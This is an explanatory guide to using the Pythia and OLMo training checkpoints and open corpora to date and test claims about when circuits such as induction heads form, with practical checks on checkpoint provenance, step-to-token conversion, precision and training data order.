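# Using Pythia and OLMo training checkpoints and open corpora to check claims about how circuits and features develop

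## Claims about how circuits and features develop, and what checking one requires

Pythia and OLMo are two families of language models, developed by the research groups EleutherAI and Ai2 respectively. Both groups published copies of each model from many points in its training, along with the training text and code. Most developers publish only the finished model, if they publish one at all. The intermediate copies let anyone examine a model early in its training and investigate when some part of it formed. This matters because one of the best-known claims about how language models develop is based on models that only their makers could examine in this way.

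### Training and the parts of a model

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, start out random. At each step, the training program feeds in a batch of text, compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to make those tokens a little more likely. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a given step. Error is usually measured by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, averaged over many tokens. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, and a fall of 0.4 nats means the correct token has become about 1.5 times as probable on (geometric) average.

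Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of stacked layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and usually an MLP, which processes each position separately. A circuit is a small set of components that together account for some behaviour. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activations that represents an identifiable property of the input, such as "this text is in French".

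The induction head is the standard example of a circuit component with a known function. Suppose the text is "Ada Quill opened the letter. Then Ada", with each name as one token. In an early layer, a previous-token head records at the position of "Quill" that the token before it was "Ada". At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer uses that record to attend to "Quill" and raises the probability of "Quill" as the next token. In general, the induction head completes the pattern A B ... A with B. This works even for names that never occurred in the training text, because the rule doesn't depend on a stored list of pairs. It takes two layers in an ordinary transformer, because a single head has no information about what preceded the token it might attend to.

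In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested for induction heads using a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. They calculated each head's prefix-matching score, which is the average share of its attention that went to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. They used random tokens to rule out heads that merely attend to something plausible. To count as an induction head, a head must also raise the probability of the token it attends to.

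### The standard case: induction heads at Anthropic

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic used that score to follow 34 models through training. The core set was twelve small transformers of one to six layers, half with MLPs and half with attention only. Another six were full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The rest were versions of the small models trained on a corpus of books, and a few models that tested a change of architecture. The team had 200 snapshots of each small model, taken every 50 steps over about 10 billion tokens, and 14 or 15 of each full-scale model, mostly taken each time the step number doubled.

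"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" investigates in-context learning in the broad sense that a model predicts tokens late in a text better than tokens near its start. The paper's in-context learning score is the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. Early in training, the two losses differed by less than 0.15 nats. The difference grew to about 0.4 nats in a window that the paper puts at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and it stayed there for the rest of training, both in small models and in the 13-billion-parameter one. Induction heads appeared in the same window, as did a small bump in the loss curve, the only interruption in its steadily flattening decline. One-layer models showed none of these changes. The paper calls the event a phase change.

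The window is less precise than its frequent quotation suggests. According to the paper's technical notes, the change in the small models happened at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. This overlaps with the learning-rate warm-up, the first 1.5 billion tokens, when the size of each update was still rising. The full-scale models had snapshots at about 2.1 billion tokens and then, for all but the two largest, at about 4.3 billion. Only one of these lies inside the window. Olsson and colleagues said that a coincidence in timing is weaker evidence when there are only 15 points in time.

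Coincidence also leaves open what drives what. Perhaps a model learns at this point to combine heads across layers in general, and induction heads are one product among several. To get at this, the team changed the architecture. An attention head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" at each earlier position, and the modified head blends each key with its predecessor:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

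Here $\alpha$ is a learned number, and $\sigma$ maps it into the range from 0 to 1. These "smeared keys" give a head information about the preceding token without relying on an earlier layer. If induction heads drive the phase change, one-layer models with smeared keys should undergo it, and they did. Two-layer models with smeared keys underwent it earlier than otherwise identical controls. The team reported the experiment only for one- and two-layer models.

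The strongest evidence in the paper comes from more than 50,000 ablations, each removing one head from a snapshot of a small model. In the version they mainly reported, the team first recorded every attention pattern, then reran the model with one head's output set to zero and the recorded patterns held fixed, so that removing the head could not change where later heads attended. In small attention-only models, nearly all in-context learning depended on the induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because removing a head can disrupt a later MLP for reasons unrelated to the head's function. The team did not ablate the full-scale models, partly because the compute required grows faster than model size.

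Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium in small models with MLPs, and only correlational in large models. They also reported some suggestive cases in large models, including a head in the 13-billion-parameter model that passed the random-token test and also matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. The causal evidence is therefore strongest for the models least like those in use, and for the large models even the evidence on timing is coarse.

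Outsiders could check parts of this from the start. Adam Scherlis of the safety research group Redwood Research reported induction heads in two-layer attention-only models. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with an idealised version avoided 99% of the increase in loss that removing the head would have caused. For the induction head, a simple approximation avoided about 65%. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, found likely induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Neither reported when the heads had formed, which would have required Anthropic's training snapshots. Anthropic released neither the snapshots nor the models, small or full-scale. Outsiders also had no access to the training corpus, a mixture of filtered web pages, internet books and smaller sources, with about 10% Python code.

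Independent runs would be especially useful here because the team trained each model once, and all models on a given corpus saw the same examples in the same order. The results from models of different sizes are therefore less independent than they look, since something unusual in the text around that point could have affected all of them. The runs on books are evidence against this explanation, but only for the small models.

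### Five kinds of claim

The statement "Induction heads form abruptly, early in training, and give a model in-context learning" contains several claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The onset of a change can be dated only to within the gap between neighbouring checkpoints, and the date depends on the measure and threshold used. It may also differ between models, so later work such as *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) has dated the transition again in models of about a billion parameters.

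Checking whether a change was abrupt requires closely spaced checkpoints, because with only one before the change and one after it, any change looks like a jump. The choice of measure can also make a gradual change look abrupt. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of exact-match accuracy, which can leap while the probability of the right answer climbs smoothly. They add that sharp changes also appear in continuous measures, so the choice of measure does not explain every case. A sharp overall change may also be the sum of gradual ones. In controlled settings, many heads acquired induction-like behaviour gradually, and their combined effect produced the jump. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how researchers held chosen activations fixed while a model trained and split the jump into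 three sub-circuits that each developed smoothly.

A claim about order is a claim that one structure appeared before another, or before the behaviour it supports. For example, in models trained to fill in missing words, attention patterns that follow syntax appeared before scores on a grammar test improved. Checking such a claim requires measuring both things at the same checkpoints, and if both appear between one checkpoint and the next, their order is unknown. The order may also be an accident of a single run, and only runs with different random seeds can rule that out. A claim about features, such as "surface features come first, abstract ones later", also requires a way to match features across checkpoints, because a direction found at one checkpoint has no automatic counterpart at the next.

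Removing a head from a finished model shows that the behaviour depends on the head at that checkpoint. Testing the stronger causal claim, that the head's formation brought the behaviour about, requires intervening in training, as in the smeared-key experiment. Barez and colleagues describe the general design as a forked run, in which two continuations start from the same checkpoint and differ in one factor, and their results are compared. Doing this faithfully requires more than the weights, because the next update also depends on the optimiser's running averages of past updates, the learning rate, and which text comes next.

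Dependence on training data is the claim that some property of the text causes a structure to form or determines when it forms. The text that the model read just as the structure appeared may not be the text that produced it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the training samples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly over the run, although the induction score rose suddenly. The heads also continued to develop when the experimenters masked 95% of the samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500, when the heads emerged.

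| Claim | Closely spaced checkpoints | Several seeds | Known data order | Searchable corpus | Resumable training state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date: the structure appears at step N | Needed | Needed to generalise beyond one run | Not needed | Not needed | Helps: rerun the window with more saves |
| Abruptness: it appears over a short stretch | Needed, with several inside the change | Helps | Helps: shows whether the text changed there | Not needed | Helps, for the same reason |
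| Order: X appears before Y | Needed, finer than the gap between X and Y | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Helps, if X and Y fall in one gap |
| Cause: X brings about Y | Helps: shows where to intervene | Needed, to tell the effect from chance variation | Needed, so that both runs read the same text | Not needed | Needed, unless one retrains from the start |
| Data dependence: property P of the text produces X | Helps | Helps | Needed, if the claim concerns what the model had read by step N | Needed | Needed for tests that alter the text mid-run |

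Anthropic's small models, with 200 snapshots each, largely met the requirements in the first two rows of the table, but they provided no data for comparing seeds. Pythia and OLMo each give outside researchers much of what the table lists, though not the same parts.

### Two uses of "developmental interpretability"

Researchers often use "developmental interpretability" for any study of how structure forms during training, as Shallow Review does in its broad category *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*. It is also the name of a specific research programme, launched in 2023 with *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, which took the induction-head paper as one of its two main motivating examples. This programme builds on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of models in which many different weight settings compute the same function. Its main measure is the local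 learning coefficient, $\lambda$, which describes the region of nearby weight settings whose loss is within a tolerance $t$ of the current loss. For small $t$, each halving of $t$ shrinks the region's volume by a factor of about $2^{\lambda}$, so a low $\lambda$ means that there are many ways to change the weights without raising the loss much. Researchers estimate $\lambda$ at each checkpoint and use the shape of the curve to infer where stages begin and end, without having to specify a circuit beforehand. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) did this for a two-layer attention-only model. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) describe the stages as running from pairs of tokens through longer token patterns and previous-token heads to induction heads,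 followed by convergence. They concede that the estimator assumes a local minimum of the loss, which a model is unlikely to have reached in mid-training, and that they cannot guarantee the estimated values, though they have some confidence in their ranking. Barez and colleagues add that researchers have largely matched changes in the curve to events they already knew of, and that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition.

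## What Pythia and OLMo release, and which questions each can answer

EleutherAI built Pythia for research on training and kept the recipe as constant as it could across model sizes. Ai2 builds the OLMo models to compete with others of their size and publishes the materials behind each one. As a result, Pythia offers many sizes and a detailed record of the first billion tokens. The OLMo models train on 10 to 20 times as much text and are more capable, but they have few public checkpoints from the beginning of training.

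### Pythia

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained one model of each size on the Pile, EleutherAI's collection of English text from 22 sources, and another on a deduplicated copy. Within each set of eight, every model received the same text in the same order, so the 70M and 12B models had seen identical text at any given step. A difference in when a circuit forms therefore cannot come from the data.

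EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model: the untrained weights at step 0, ten checkpoints at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. Each step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, so a full run uses about 300 billion. The ten doubling checkpoints cover the first 1.07 billion tokens, and those from step 1,000 onward are 2.1 billion tokens apart.

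This grid is better suited to very early events than to the phase change that Olsson and colleagues put at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Pythia has checkpoints at 1.07, 2.10, 4.19 and 6.29 billion tokens, so only one falls in that range. Anthropic's full-scale models had no better coverage there. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* reports that the earliest Pythia 1B checkpoints require 32-bit arithmetic, because a nearly untrained model's attention values are too small for the 16-bit format and the ratios computed from them become undefined.

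The standard Pile contains 334 billion tokens when counted with Pythia's tokenizer, so a training run of 300 billion tokens covers about 90% of it, and the standard models were never trained on the rest. The deduplicated Pile contains 207 billion tokens, so a run of the same length makes about one and a half passes over it, and text begins to repeat near step 98,700.

A word count over the whole standard Pile includes text that no standard model was trained on. For this reason, Biderman and colleagues urge anyone studying the effect of the data to use their loading tool, which reproduces the batch for each step. In a deduplicated model, a change late in training could come from training on the same text a second time. The team found no sign that the second pass hurt benchmark scores, but that doesn't rule out changes inside the model.

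Pythia's main strength is comparisons across model sizes, though size isn't the only thing that varies. The peak learning rate falls from 0.001 for the 70M model to 0.00012 for the 12B model. According to Pythia Paths, an independent guide to the suite's files, the two largest models also started from a different initialisation. The 1B model has 128 attention heads (16 layers of eight), fewer than the 160M model's 144, so the share of heads that are induction heads is a better measure of the effect of size than a raw count. The parameter counts in model names include the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving these tables out when comparing sizes, which reduces the 70M model's count to 19 million.

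Each Pythia layer runs its attention heads and MLP in parallel on the same input, whereas in the original transformer the MLP comes after the heads and can use their output. A circuit that needs a head and then an MLP therefore takes at least two layers in Pythia but can fit in one layer of the original design. Biderman and colleagues used the parallel arrangement at all sizes because it was becoming common in the largest models, although the usual advice was against it below about 6 billion parameters. They also trained the models under a billion parameters with batches four to eight times the usual size. Because these models process more tokens per step than most small models, a circuit that forms after a typical number of tokens may look early when dated in steps.

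EleutherAI added two smaller models, with 14 million and 31 million parameters, in November 2023, according to the changelog on Ecosyste.ms. Interpretability researchers had asked for something smaller with the same training setup, according to the model card for *Pythia-14M-deduped*. The 14M model has six layers with four attention heads each, and only 1.2 million of its parameters are outside the token embedding and unembedding matrices. EleutherAI also released nine more training runs with different seeds, called PolyPythias, for each of the five sizes up to 410M. The model card for *pythia 410m seed8* links to the shuffled training text for every seed.

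Pythia's models have limited capabilities. Biderman and colleagues found that they performed about as well as the OPT and BLOOM models of the same size from 2022. The Pythia models are all English-only and had a single stage of pretraining, with no later instruction tuning. If a finished model can't do a task, researchers won't find a circuit for that task at any of its checkpoints.

### OLMo and OLMoE

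In *OLMo* (2024), Ai2 argues for publishing training text because outsiders otherwise struggle to study how data affects what a model can do. The accompanying corpus, described in *Dolma* (2024), has about three trillion tokens. *Dolma* also compares Pythia 1B with an early OLMo model of about a billion parameters, trained on nearly ten times as much text. The OLMo model answered 58.1% of the easier school science questions in a test called ARC, against Pythia's 50.2%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Pythia was slightly ahead, with 61.8% against 60.7%. At this size, the additional text brought a modest improvement, and the large gains came with later OLMo models.

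*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* used the July 2024 version of OLMo 1B, whose public checkpoints run from step 1,000, at about 2 billion tokens, to about 3 trillion tokens. It also used OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that replaces the single MLP in each layer with 64 smaller "experts" and uses eight of them for each token, so about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters are active at a time. OLMoE's training ran to 5.1 trillion tokens, but its earliest public checkpoint is at 20 billion. The paper found the induction circuit already in place at that checkpoint, so the circuit could have formed at any point in the first 20 billion tokens.

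### OLMo 2

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) presents models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, along with their full training data, code, logs and thousands of checkpoints. Ai2 later added a 1B model. According to the model card for *OLMo 2 0425 1B*, main pretraining used 4 trillion tokens for the 1B and 7B models, 5 trillion for the 13B and 6 trillion for the 32B. The main corpus has 3.9 trillion tokens, so the 13B and 32B models trained on some of it more than once.

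The second stage, which Ai2 calls mid-training, uses 50 billion to 300 billion tokens of selected text. About half is high-quality web pages, and the rest is academic writing, questions and answers, instructions and mathematics. For the 7B model, Ai2 ran this stage three times with the data in different orders, then averaged the weights of the three results. No single run produced the final 7B model, so a circuit found in the last checkpoint of one run might look different in the average. The 13B and 32B models are also averages. For the 1B model, Ai2 kept one of three runs, so it is the cleanest OLMo 2 model for following a circuit to the end.

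According to Ai2's *OLMo* code repository, checkpoints are available at least every 1,000 steps. The repository also contains the training settings and links to the logs and data files, although Ai2 has moved current work to a newer repository. Because batch sizes differ, 1,000 steps cover about 2.1 billion tokens for the OLMo 2 1B model, 4.2 billion for the 7B and 8.4 billion for the 13B. Step 10,000 therefore represents a different amount of text in each of these models, whereas it represents the same amount in every Pythia model.

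The 1B model's Hugging Face page has fewer checkpoints from early in training than promised, with only steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000. Ai2 later released *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, which has 37 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps from 0 to 36,000, covering about 76 billion tokens. Ai2 produced them by training again from the original starting weights. Large training runs don't repeat exactly even with the same settings, so these checkpoints come from a model that is similar but not identical to the official one. Ai2 suggests comparing the two at the four steps they share.

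In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off a model's activations, on all 37 checkpoints. A probe that told sentences with morally loaded words from neutral ones crossed its onset threshold at step 1,000, the first checkpoint after the untrained model. With this spacing, that onset can only be placed somewhere in the first 2.1 billion tokens. A harder probe, for sentences whose moral sense depends on how mild words combine, crossed at step 5,000 on average, with a range of 4,000 to 7,000 across four probe seeds. The spacing is fine enough to be useful for this later onset, and the measurement noise is larger than the gap between checkpoints.

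### Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes 7B and 32B models trained in three stages before any instruction tuning. Main pretraining uses 5.93 trillion tokens for the 7B model and 5.5 trillion for the 32B. Mid-training uses 100 billion tokens, and a third stage of 50 billion (7B) or 100 billion (32B) extends the length of text the models can handle. The team released checkpoints from all three stages, the exact data mixtures, the larger pools they came from, and the code and logs. They did the same for the later training that turns the base models into assistants and into "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Pythia has no equivalent of these later stages.

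Olmo 3's later training stages are short but have large effects. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B averaged 23.3 on a group of mathematics tests after main pretraining, 59.8 after mid-training and 54.6 after the long-text stage. Its code score went from 19.6 to 32.1 to 30.9. More than half of the final mathematics score came during mid-training, which used less than 2% of the tokens. Anyone studying how a mathematical circuit forms in Olmo 3 therefore needs the mid-training checkpoints. They also have to account for a change in the data at the same point, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in the mid-training mixture.

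Olmo 3 7B step numbers also need converting to tokens. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists the checkpoints used at each training stage. The last numbered step in each stage implies about 4.2 million tokens per step in main pretraining, 2.1 million in mid-training and 4.2 million in the final stage. A curve plotted against steps would therefore show mid-training at twice its proper width relative to the other stages.

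In three of every four Olmo 3 layers, a head can attend only to the previous 4,096 tokens, so an induction head in such a layer can't use an occurrence of the current token from further back. The 7B model's learning rate rises over the first 2,000 steps, or 8.4 billion tokens. If its induction heads form around the point in training that Olsson and colleagues reported, they form while the learning rate is still rising, as they did in Anthropic's small models.

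Olmo Hybrid, a 7B model from 2026, changes the architecture more radically. Merrill and colleagues replaced three-quarters of the attention layers with recurrent ones, which carry forward a running summary of the text and don't look back at individual tokens. They kept most of the training recipe close to Olmo 3 7B's, and the new model reached the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens. Comparing how the two models develop could test whether induction depends on having many attention layers. The comparison would be imperfect because the hybrid has fewer heads per layer and slightly more parameters, and its mid-training used a different data mixture and larger batches.

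### Choosing between them

The table lists main pretraining first, with later stages after a plus sign. GSM8K is a set of school math word problems, and HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks. "Tuned" marks scores measured after instruction tuning, which are not comparable with the base-model scores.

| Models | Earliest trained checkpoint | Spacing after that | Training text | Runs from different seeds | Total tokens | Capability |
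|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14M to 12B | 2.1M tokens | Doubling to 1.07B, then every 2.1B from step 1,000 | Open, with a tool that gives the batch for each step | Ten up to 410M, one above | 300B | Similar to 2022 models of the same size |
| OLMo 1B (July 2024) | 2B | Multiples of 1,000 steps (2.1B) | Open | One | 3T | GSM8K 11% (tuned) |
| OLMoE, 1B active of 7B | 20B | At most 21B early on | Open | One | 5.1T | – |
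| OLMo 2 1B | 2.1B in the re-run, 21B in the original | 2.1B to 76B in the re-run, 21B in the original's early part | Open, with data files | One, then three for mid-training | 4T + 50B | GSM8K 68% (tuned) |
| OLMo 2 7B | About 1B | At most 4.2B | Open, with data files | One, then three for mid-training | 3.9T + 50B | GSM8K 67%, HumanEval 16% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 4.2B | Multiples of 1,000 steps (4.2B) | Open, with exact mixtures | One | 5.9T + 100B + 50B | GSM8K 76%, HumanEval 49% |

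Pythia is the better choice for studying anything that may begin in the first few billion tokens. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues tracked when models come to prefer correct word forms, such as "books" over "book" after "I love". In Pythia, the probabilities began to change by about 100 million tokens, and the suite has six checkpoints in that span besides the untrained one. Olmo 3 7B has no checkpoints between its untrained weights and 4.2 billion tokens, so they note that it can't show when the change begins.

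Pythia's advantage is largest below 1 billion tokens and shrinks quickly after that. From step 1,000 onwards, the OLMo 2 1B re-run's checkpoints are the same number of tokens apart as Pythia's, so it is a good second model for studying anything that develops between about 2 billion and 76 billion tokens. The token counts at which something develops still won't match exactly between the two, because the families use different tokenizers, so a billion tokens is a different amount of text in each.

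Pythia is also the better choice for claims about model size. OLMo 2 has four sizes, the smallest with a billion parameters, and they differ in batch size, total training tokens and number of passes over the corpus. If a circuit forms earlier in the 13B model than in the 1B, any of these differences could be the reason, rather than size.

OLMo is the better choice for studying changes late in training. A Pythia run ends at 300 billion tokens, about 5% of the way through Olmo 3's main pretraining, and some changes come later than that. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* also tracked heads that attend mostly to the first token of a text, whatever that token is, and in OLMoE these did not make up half of all heads until 419 billion tokens. Only the OLMo models can be used to test whether an early circuit survives trillions of further tokens or a change of data in mid-training.

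They are also useful for studying tasks that Pythia can't do, once a test confirms that the newer model can. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues gave models ten words and measured the probability of picking the three most unlike each other. On one example list, that probability grew over training in Olmo 3 but not in Pythia 70M or 12B, a difference they attribute to Olmo 3's far larger amount of training text. Across all 16 lists, however, models in both families gave the ten most divergent of the 120 possible sets of three about as much probability as chance would. Mathematics and programming, where the scores in the table are well above zero, look like safer choices.

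A study can also use both families. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used OLMo 2 7B as its main model, on the grounds that no better open model under 10 billion parameters was known to have enough checkpoints. The study used ten checkpoints, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 billion to about 4 trillion tokens, and then repeated the analysis on Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B. Olmo 3 7B scores higher on most benchmarks, but OLMo 2 7B is still better for this kind of design because its first checkpoint comes after about a quarter as many tokens.

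Computing time and storage may determine the choice for small groups. Reblitz-Richardson's experiments took about six hours on a single laptop, and Pythia Paths describes working with a few checkpoints of the 14M to 70M models as equally manageable. Storage needs grow faster than computing time. The guide estimates that all 154 checkpoints for ten seeds take up tens or hundreds of gigabytes, and that reconstructing the exact order of the corpus takes hundreds more.

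Neither Pythia nor OLMo includes several full pretraining runs of a model with a billion parameters or more. The three mid-training runs of OLMo 2 7B all start from the same checkpoint, so they can show whether a late change repeats, but not whether an early one does. Both families also lack closely spaced checkpoints between 1 and 5 billion tokens, where they are most needed to test the induction-head claim. Researchers can add their own by restarting from a published checkpoint and saving more often, as Ai2 did from step 0. Restarting from a later step also requires the optimiser's state. Pythia Paths finds optimiser-state files for many Pythia checkpoints, but cautions against assuming an exact continuation until a one-step replay has matched the original.

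## Confirming which model and which text a checkpoint stands for

A checkpoint's name, such as "pythia-1.4b, step1000", can later refer to different files. EleutherAI has renamed its models, retrained the whole suite and replaced files years after release. A researcher can therefore correctly identify when a circuit forms in the downloaded weights but attribute the result to the wrong model. Researchers can catch most of these errors by pinning the commit, converting the step to tokens, comparing the files, setting the precision and reproducing a published score, in that order. They can then determine which text the model had been trained on by that checkpoint.

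### Pin the commit

Hugging Face hosts both model families. Each model has a repository, and each Pythia checkpoint is a branch of it, such as "step3000". The files on a branch can change, but a commit hash permanently identifies one exact state of the repository. Researchers who download a checkpoint by its commit hash and report the hash in their paper let others download the same files.

According to Pythia Paths, the repositories named pythia-14m and pythia-31m held models trained on the deduplicated Pile until late February 2026. They now hold models trained on the standard Pile, and the old files have moved to names ending in "-deduped". EleutherAI's README, in a March 2025 copy on Ecosyste.ms, nevertheless lists both models as standard and mentions plans to train deduplicated versions. EleutherAI's card for the moved 14M model still has a note that no non-deduplicated variant exists.

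Two papers on "pythia-14m" may therefore describe models trained on different text. The fault also affects PolyPythias, the set of runs with different seeds. Seeds 1 to 9 used the standard Pile, but Pythia Paths found that the archived 14M and 31M evaluations for seed 0, the original run, point to commits that are now in the deduplicated history. At those two sizes, seed 0 in the archived evaluations differs from the other seeds in training text as well as seed. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection page still lists the deduplicated models where seed 0 belongs. Anyone repeating the comparison can avoid this by using the current pythia-14m and pythia-31m, or by leaving seed 0 out.

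### Convert the step to tokens

In the current Pythia suite, the number of tokens is the step number times 2,097,152, so step 1,000 is at 2.097 billion tokens. EleutherAI replaced the first release in April 2023 but keeps it online under names ending in "v0". In that release, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches of about 4 million tokens and ran for 71,500 updates, with a checkpoint every 500. EleutherAI doubled the step labels for these models so that each label would mark the same number of tokens as it does for the other sizes. The "step1000" checkpoint of pythia-1.4b-v0 is therefore update 500, at 2.1 billion tokens, and multiplying its label by the model's true batch size gives twice the correct number of tokens.

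The v0 models also lack the checkpoints between step 0 and step 512. Another difference, according to the card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M*, is that the learning rate of the v0 6.9B and 12B models fell to zero by the end of training, while that of the smaller ones fell to 10% of its starting value. The card also has a table of the names used before January 2023, when EleutherAI began counting the embedding tables in a model's size. Today's 70M model was then called 19M, the 410M was 350M and the 1B was 800M. Some links to the training logs still use the old names.

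OLMo labels are easier to check because many include both the step and the token count. The branch "step56000-tokens117B" of the July 2024 OLMo 1B works out to about 2.1 million tokens per step. For OLMoE, 20 billion tokens at step 5,000 works out to about 4 million. If the tokens per step don't match the batch size in the training settings, either the label or the settings belong to another run.

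### Compare the files

A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice two different files never share one. Researchers usually compare a file's hash with the publisher's to detect a corrupted download. Comparing the hashes of different checkpoints is just as useful, because it shows whether any of the files are identical.

The worst known fault in Pythia's files is that some checkpoints are copies of other checkpoints. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, an undated account of an attempt to repeat part of the 2.8B run, lists five generations of repositories for that size. In the third, every checkpoint is a copy of the final weights of an earlier run. In the fifth, currently named pythia-2.8b, the fault depends on the file format. Two single-file formats contain the same almost fully trained weights at every step. A third format, split across several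 files, contains the deduplicated model's weights from the matching step.

Someone who loaded one of the single-file formats would find induction heads fully formed at step 0, which is absurd enough to notice. The split format would show a normal course of development, so a researcher using it could miss the problem and report that deduplication makes no difference. According to the same account, EleutherAI is now repairing the files, so the version a study used depends on the commit it loaded.

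A mismatch between hashes can also be harmless. EleutherAI's model cards describe the branch "step143000" as exactly the same checkpoint as "main", the default download. Pythia Paths compared the two for the deduplicated 70M model and found that the older PyTorch weight files matched but the files in the newer safetensors format did not. This may be because the safetensors files were converted later. The commit history of EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b-deduped*, for example, shows that an automated account added a safetensors version two months after the original upload. When hashes differ, loading both files and comparing the weights number by number will show whether the weights are the same.

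Studies use step 0 as the untrained baseline, so it needs its own check. In *Model init does not correspond to paper's (and pre-trained weights') initialization scheme*, jacobpfau reports that when a model is created afresh from its configuration, Hugging Face's code draws the starting weights by a different scheme from EleutherAI's. Using the released step 0 files avoids this problem.

The 6.9B and 12B Pythia models were initialised differently from the smaller ones, so not all sizes are comparable. Pythia Paths attributes the difference to a value missing from the two models' configuration files, and cites a discussion on EleutherAI's issue tracker. The model cards don't mention this. A researcher can check the initialisation by comparing the spread of the weights at step 0 across sizes, and should do so before attributing an early difference in the two largest models to size.

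### Set the numerical precision

Weights and activations can be stored in 32 bits or in one of two 16-bit formats, either of which can distort a measurement. The fp16 format keeps about three significant digits but can't represent very small numbers. The bf16 format covers nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers but keeps only two or three digits.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* used 32-bit arithmetic for the earliest Pythia 1B checkpoints because fp16's range was too narrow for them. It used fp16 for OLMo and OLMoE, whose first checkpoints come much later in training. If a script ran the early Pythia checkpoints in fp16 and replaced undefined attention ratios with zero, it would report that no heads had formed, even if some had.

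The danger with bf16 is losing digits, which matters most when a calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) rewrites the attention in DeiT-Tiny, a small image model, so that products become differences of squares. In bf16, one step of the rewritten attention had a relative error of 57% when the program rounded the large sums before subtracting them, and 14% when it subtracted the squares pair by pair. Standard attention doesn't use this rewriting, so these figures don't apply to Pythia, but a script that subtracts two nearly equal measurements in bf16 runs the same kind of risk.

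The number format used in training is a poor basis for choosing the format for analysis. EleutherAI trained every size in fp16 except the 1B model, which it switched to bf16 after a loss spike it couldn't fix. Using 32 bits doubles the memory needed but is usually practical at these sizes. The format should stay the same at every checkpoint, or a change of format will look like a change in the model.

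### Reproduce a published score

Running a test with a known result checks everything from the download to the code. EleutherAI publishes benchmark results by model and step, but according to the README, they come from an old version of its evaluation software, and the current version may not reproduce them. Pythia Paths counted reports for only 27 of the 154 checkpoints in the zero-shot results for the deduplicated 70M model, and those reports give the branch but not the commit.

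Benchmark accuracy is even less useful for small models. The card for Pythia-70M lists an MMLU score of 25.9, and guessing among four options earns about 25, so a broken copy of the model could score the same. Benchmarks also can't distinguish v0 from the current suite, because EleutherAI found no difference in performance between them. The loss on a fixed set of text is a better test. EleutherAI has put the training loss curves online, so a researcher can measure the loss at an early, a middle and a late checkpoint and check that it falls roughly as the published curve does. This would have exposed the cloned 2.8B checkpoints, but not the ones that develop normally under the wrong name.

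### Look up the text behind a step

Pythia models were trained on token windows in a fixed order. EleutherAI made these windows by tokenising the Pile's documents, shuffling them, joining them end to end and cutting up the result. Someone who downloads the documents and repeats this process will get a different order, and the standard models were not trained on about a tenth of the corpus. The README therefore recommends EleutherAI's own tokenised files. One set is already shuffled and cut into windows, and a script called the batch viewer extracts the windows for any range of training steps from it.

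The windows are 2,049 tokens long, although the models read 2,048 at a time. Replying to a question from prakharg24 (2023, *Batch Viewer*) on Pythia's GitHub page, Hailey Schoelkopf of EleutherAI explained that the first 2,048 tokens are the input and the last 2,048 are the correct answers, which are the same text shifted by one place. The model therefore never has to predict the first token of a window.

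Schoelkopf also gave the rule for finding a window. Counting from zero, item $j$ of the batch at step $k$ is row

$$r = 1024\,k + j, \qquad 0 \le j \le 1023.$$

Suppose that an induction head is absent at the step 1,000 checkpoint and present at step 2,000. By step 1,000 the model has made 1,000 updates, using batches 0 to 999, as Pietro Lesci notes in a repackaged version of the deduplicated data with one file per checkpoint. The text read in between is in batches 1,000 to 1,999:

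- The first row is 1,024 × 1,000 = 1,024,000.
- The last row is 1,024 × 1,999 + 1,023 = 2,047,999.
- That makes 1,024,000 windows, each with 2,048 tokens to predict, or 2.097 billion tokens in all.

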